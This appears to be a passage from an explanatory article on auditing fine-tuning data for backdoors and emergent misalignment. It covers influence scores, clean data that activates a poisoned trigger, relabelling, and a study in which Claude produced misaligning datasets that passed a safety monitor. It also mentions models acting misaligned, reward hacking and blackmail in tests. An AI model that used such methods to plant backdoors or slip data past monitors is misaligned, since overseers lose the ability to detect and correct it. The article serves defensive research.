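| The 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The scores clearly carry information about groups of examples. In another test, compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on only the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on only the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

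But the benefit for an auditor was modest. Removing 1,180 well-chosen examples lowered the rate by five points, while removing 1,180 poorly chosen ones raised it by almost ten. All of the removed examples were bad advice, so a partial clean-up can make a model worse, just as a partial recount can elect the wrong candidate.

Identifying bad examples is also different from identifying the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, the safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), while the influence scores were less accurate (0.917). Yet removing examples by influence score changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them by classifier score.

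The scores worked best on the model that produced them. The examples ranked most influential overlapped only partly across model families, so a developer who switches to a new model should recalculate the scores.

A more serious limitation is that the developer has to know which behaviour to look for. Paulo and colleagues calculated ∇φ from answers that the misaligned model had already given. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such answers. Influence estimates can therefore help trace a known problem to its source, but can't show that a dataset has no unknown ones. A developer could use part of the budget on high-scoring examples and the rest on random ones, as Xia and colleagues do with training steps.

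### When clean data strengthens the poison

An influence score describes the effect of a small change to one example while everything else stays the same. Larger corrections can have unexpected effects, because what a model learns from one example depends on the others. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, poisoned data had little effect until the researchers added clean data of the same kind.

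In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, but it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

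Three other experiments gave similar results. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of reward hacking, with an instruction that asks for it | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
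| Images of digits with a white patch, wrongly labelled 7 | Reading other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture, produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Every one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the training data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the number task, which ordinary questions don't contain, so the poisoning has no visible effect. The clean lists contain the number task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

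They express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison. The constants a and c stand for the model's earlier habits. They work like a extra examples of the task and c extra examples of the trigger, all without the behaviour.

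With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%. With the same matching clean examples but only 500 poisoned ones, L is 25%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why very many poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean ones, as happened with a second language model.

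This creates two problems for auditors. A developer who tests a supplier's data by fine-tuning a trial model on it alone may see nothing wrong, approve the data and then mix it with clean data that activates the backdoor. Correcting only part of a dataset can also activate a backdoor. A model trained on 30,000 number lists never answered in German when all the lists were poisoned, but did so 58.7% of the time when 30% were poisoned and the rest were clean. An auditor who replaced 70% of the poisoned lists with clean ones would therefore have created a backdoor that the original data didn't produce.

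How an auditor replaces an example also matters. The clean lists in this experiment came from prompts without the name Michael. If the auditor kept the name and replaced only the list, the new example would show the trigger without the German influence. This should weaken the backdoor, by the reasoning of Clarke and colleagues.

Clean data doesn't always strengthen poison. It made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and it almost eliminated the transfer of a hidden trait in an earlier study that Clarke and colleagues cite. In Clarke and colleagues' own work, the German backdoor disappeared when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, or when they took the names out of the prompts. Their language-model experiments used two small models and data they had constructed themselves, so nobody knows how often the effect occurs in practice. But an auditor can't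 assume that each correction brings the model closer to what it would have learned from clean data.

### Harmful data that passes inspection

Even an audit of every example can fail if each one looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to produce fine-tuning examples that would cause misalignment in a small test model and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude produced nine such datasets, and that the researchers reproduced the effect on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and on Qwen 3.6 27B.

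A better rule for choosing examples would not have helped, because the check itself failed. According to Voss, the monitor judged examples individually and passed a dataset if it flagged fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100. A percentage limit is also weak because it allows more bad examples as a dataset grows, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number an attacker needs stays about the same.

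Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe their test as deliberately one-sided. The monitor is also only one of several defences at Anthropic. Their result shows that this kind of screening can miss harmful data, but it doesn't measure how often an outside attacker without access to the monitor would succeed. They suggest using such datasets to test and improve future monitors.

A poisoned example can be authentic and correctly labelled and still have an effect that the developer doesn't want. Clarke and colleagues took theirs from a list of 208 bird names in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. An auditor who compared the examples with the book would find no alterations, but training on them, together with names that are still in use, made the models write as if they lived in the 19th century. Restoring the true values would not prevent this, because the records already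 contain them.

*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, reports a similar effect from data with no malicious content. After fine-tuning on examples of unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% for scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on openly bad code. Such low rates are hard to interpret because, in the reward-hacking experiment of Clarke and colleagues, the judge rated 4.3% of answers as misaligned even before any fine-tuning. The studies used different models and judges, but some of the 5.9% may also come from the judge rather than the data.

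Inspecting the data isn't enough, so the developer also has to test the trained model, preferably with prompts that resemble parts of the training data. In the reward-hacking experiment, the model trained on mixed data gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with the trigger instruction and 4.5% with an ordinary one. With a similar instruction that the model had never seen, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% before fine-tuning. Testers may therefore find a backdoor by using a prompt close enough to the trigger, even if it isn't an exact match.

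### Removal, relabelling and retraining

Removing a suspicious example is the easiest correction, but it may achieve little if enough bad examples remain. Paulo and colleagues trained one model on all 5,900 examples of the bad career advice and another on a random 5% of them, about 300. The model trained on 5% became slightly more misaligned than the one trained on the full set.

Relabelling takes more work than deletion, because a person or another model has to write a new answer, but it can also be more effective. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly artificial test. They found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different model's removed these behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. This may be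 because a new answer shows the model what to do instead, whereas after a deletion the model can still learn the same behaviour from the remaining data.

Only retraining shows whether a correction worked, and it can use up much of the budget. Suppose a developer can afford to relabel 2,000 examples, and one fine-tuning run costs as much as relabelling 200. Comparing two corrections with three runs each would leave enough to relabel 800 examples. Testing one correction with 12 runs, as Paulo and colleagues did, would exceed the budget.

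In the recount game, anyone can check a proposed set of recounts by adding up votes, but checking a proposed correction to training data takes at least one training run. If the developer sorts the suspicious examples into 20 groups, there are about a million combinations of groups to correct. Testing each group separately isn't enough, because the effect of correcting several groups together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The developer can use influence estimates to choose a few promising combinations, then test those by retraining.

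Retraining a large model from scratch is rarely affordable. Continuing to train it on clean data costs less, and Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they tried only three mixtures and could not explain the difference.
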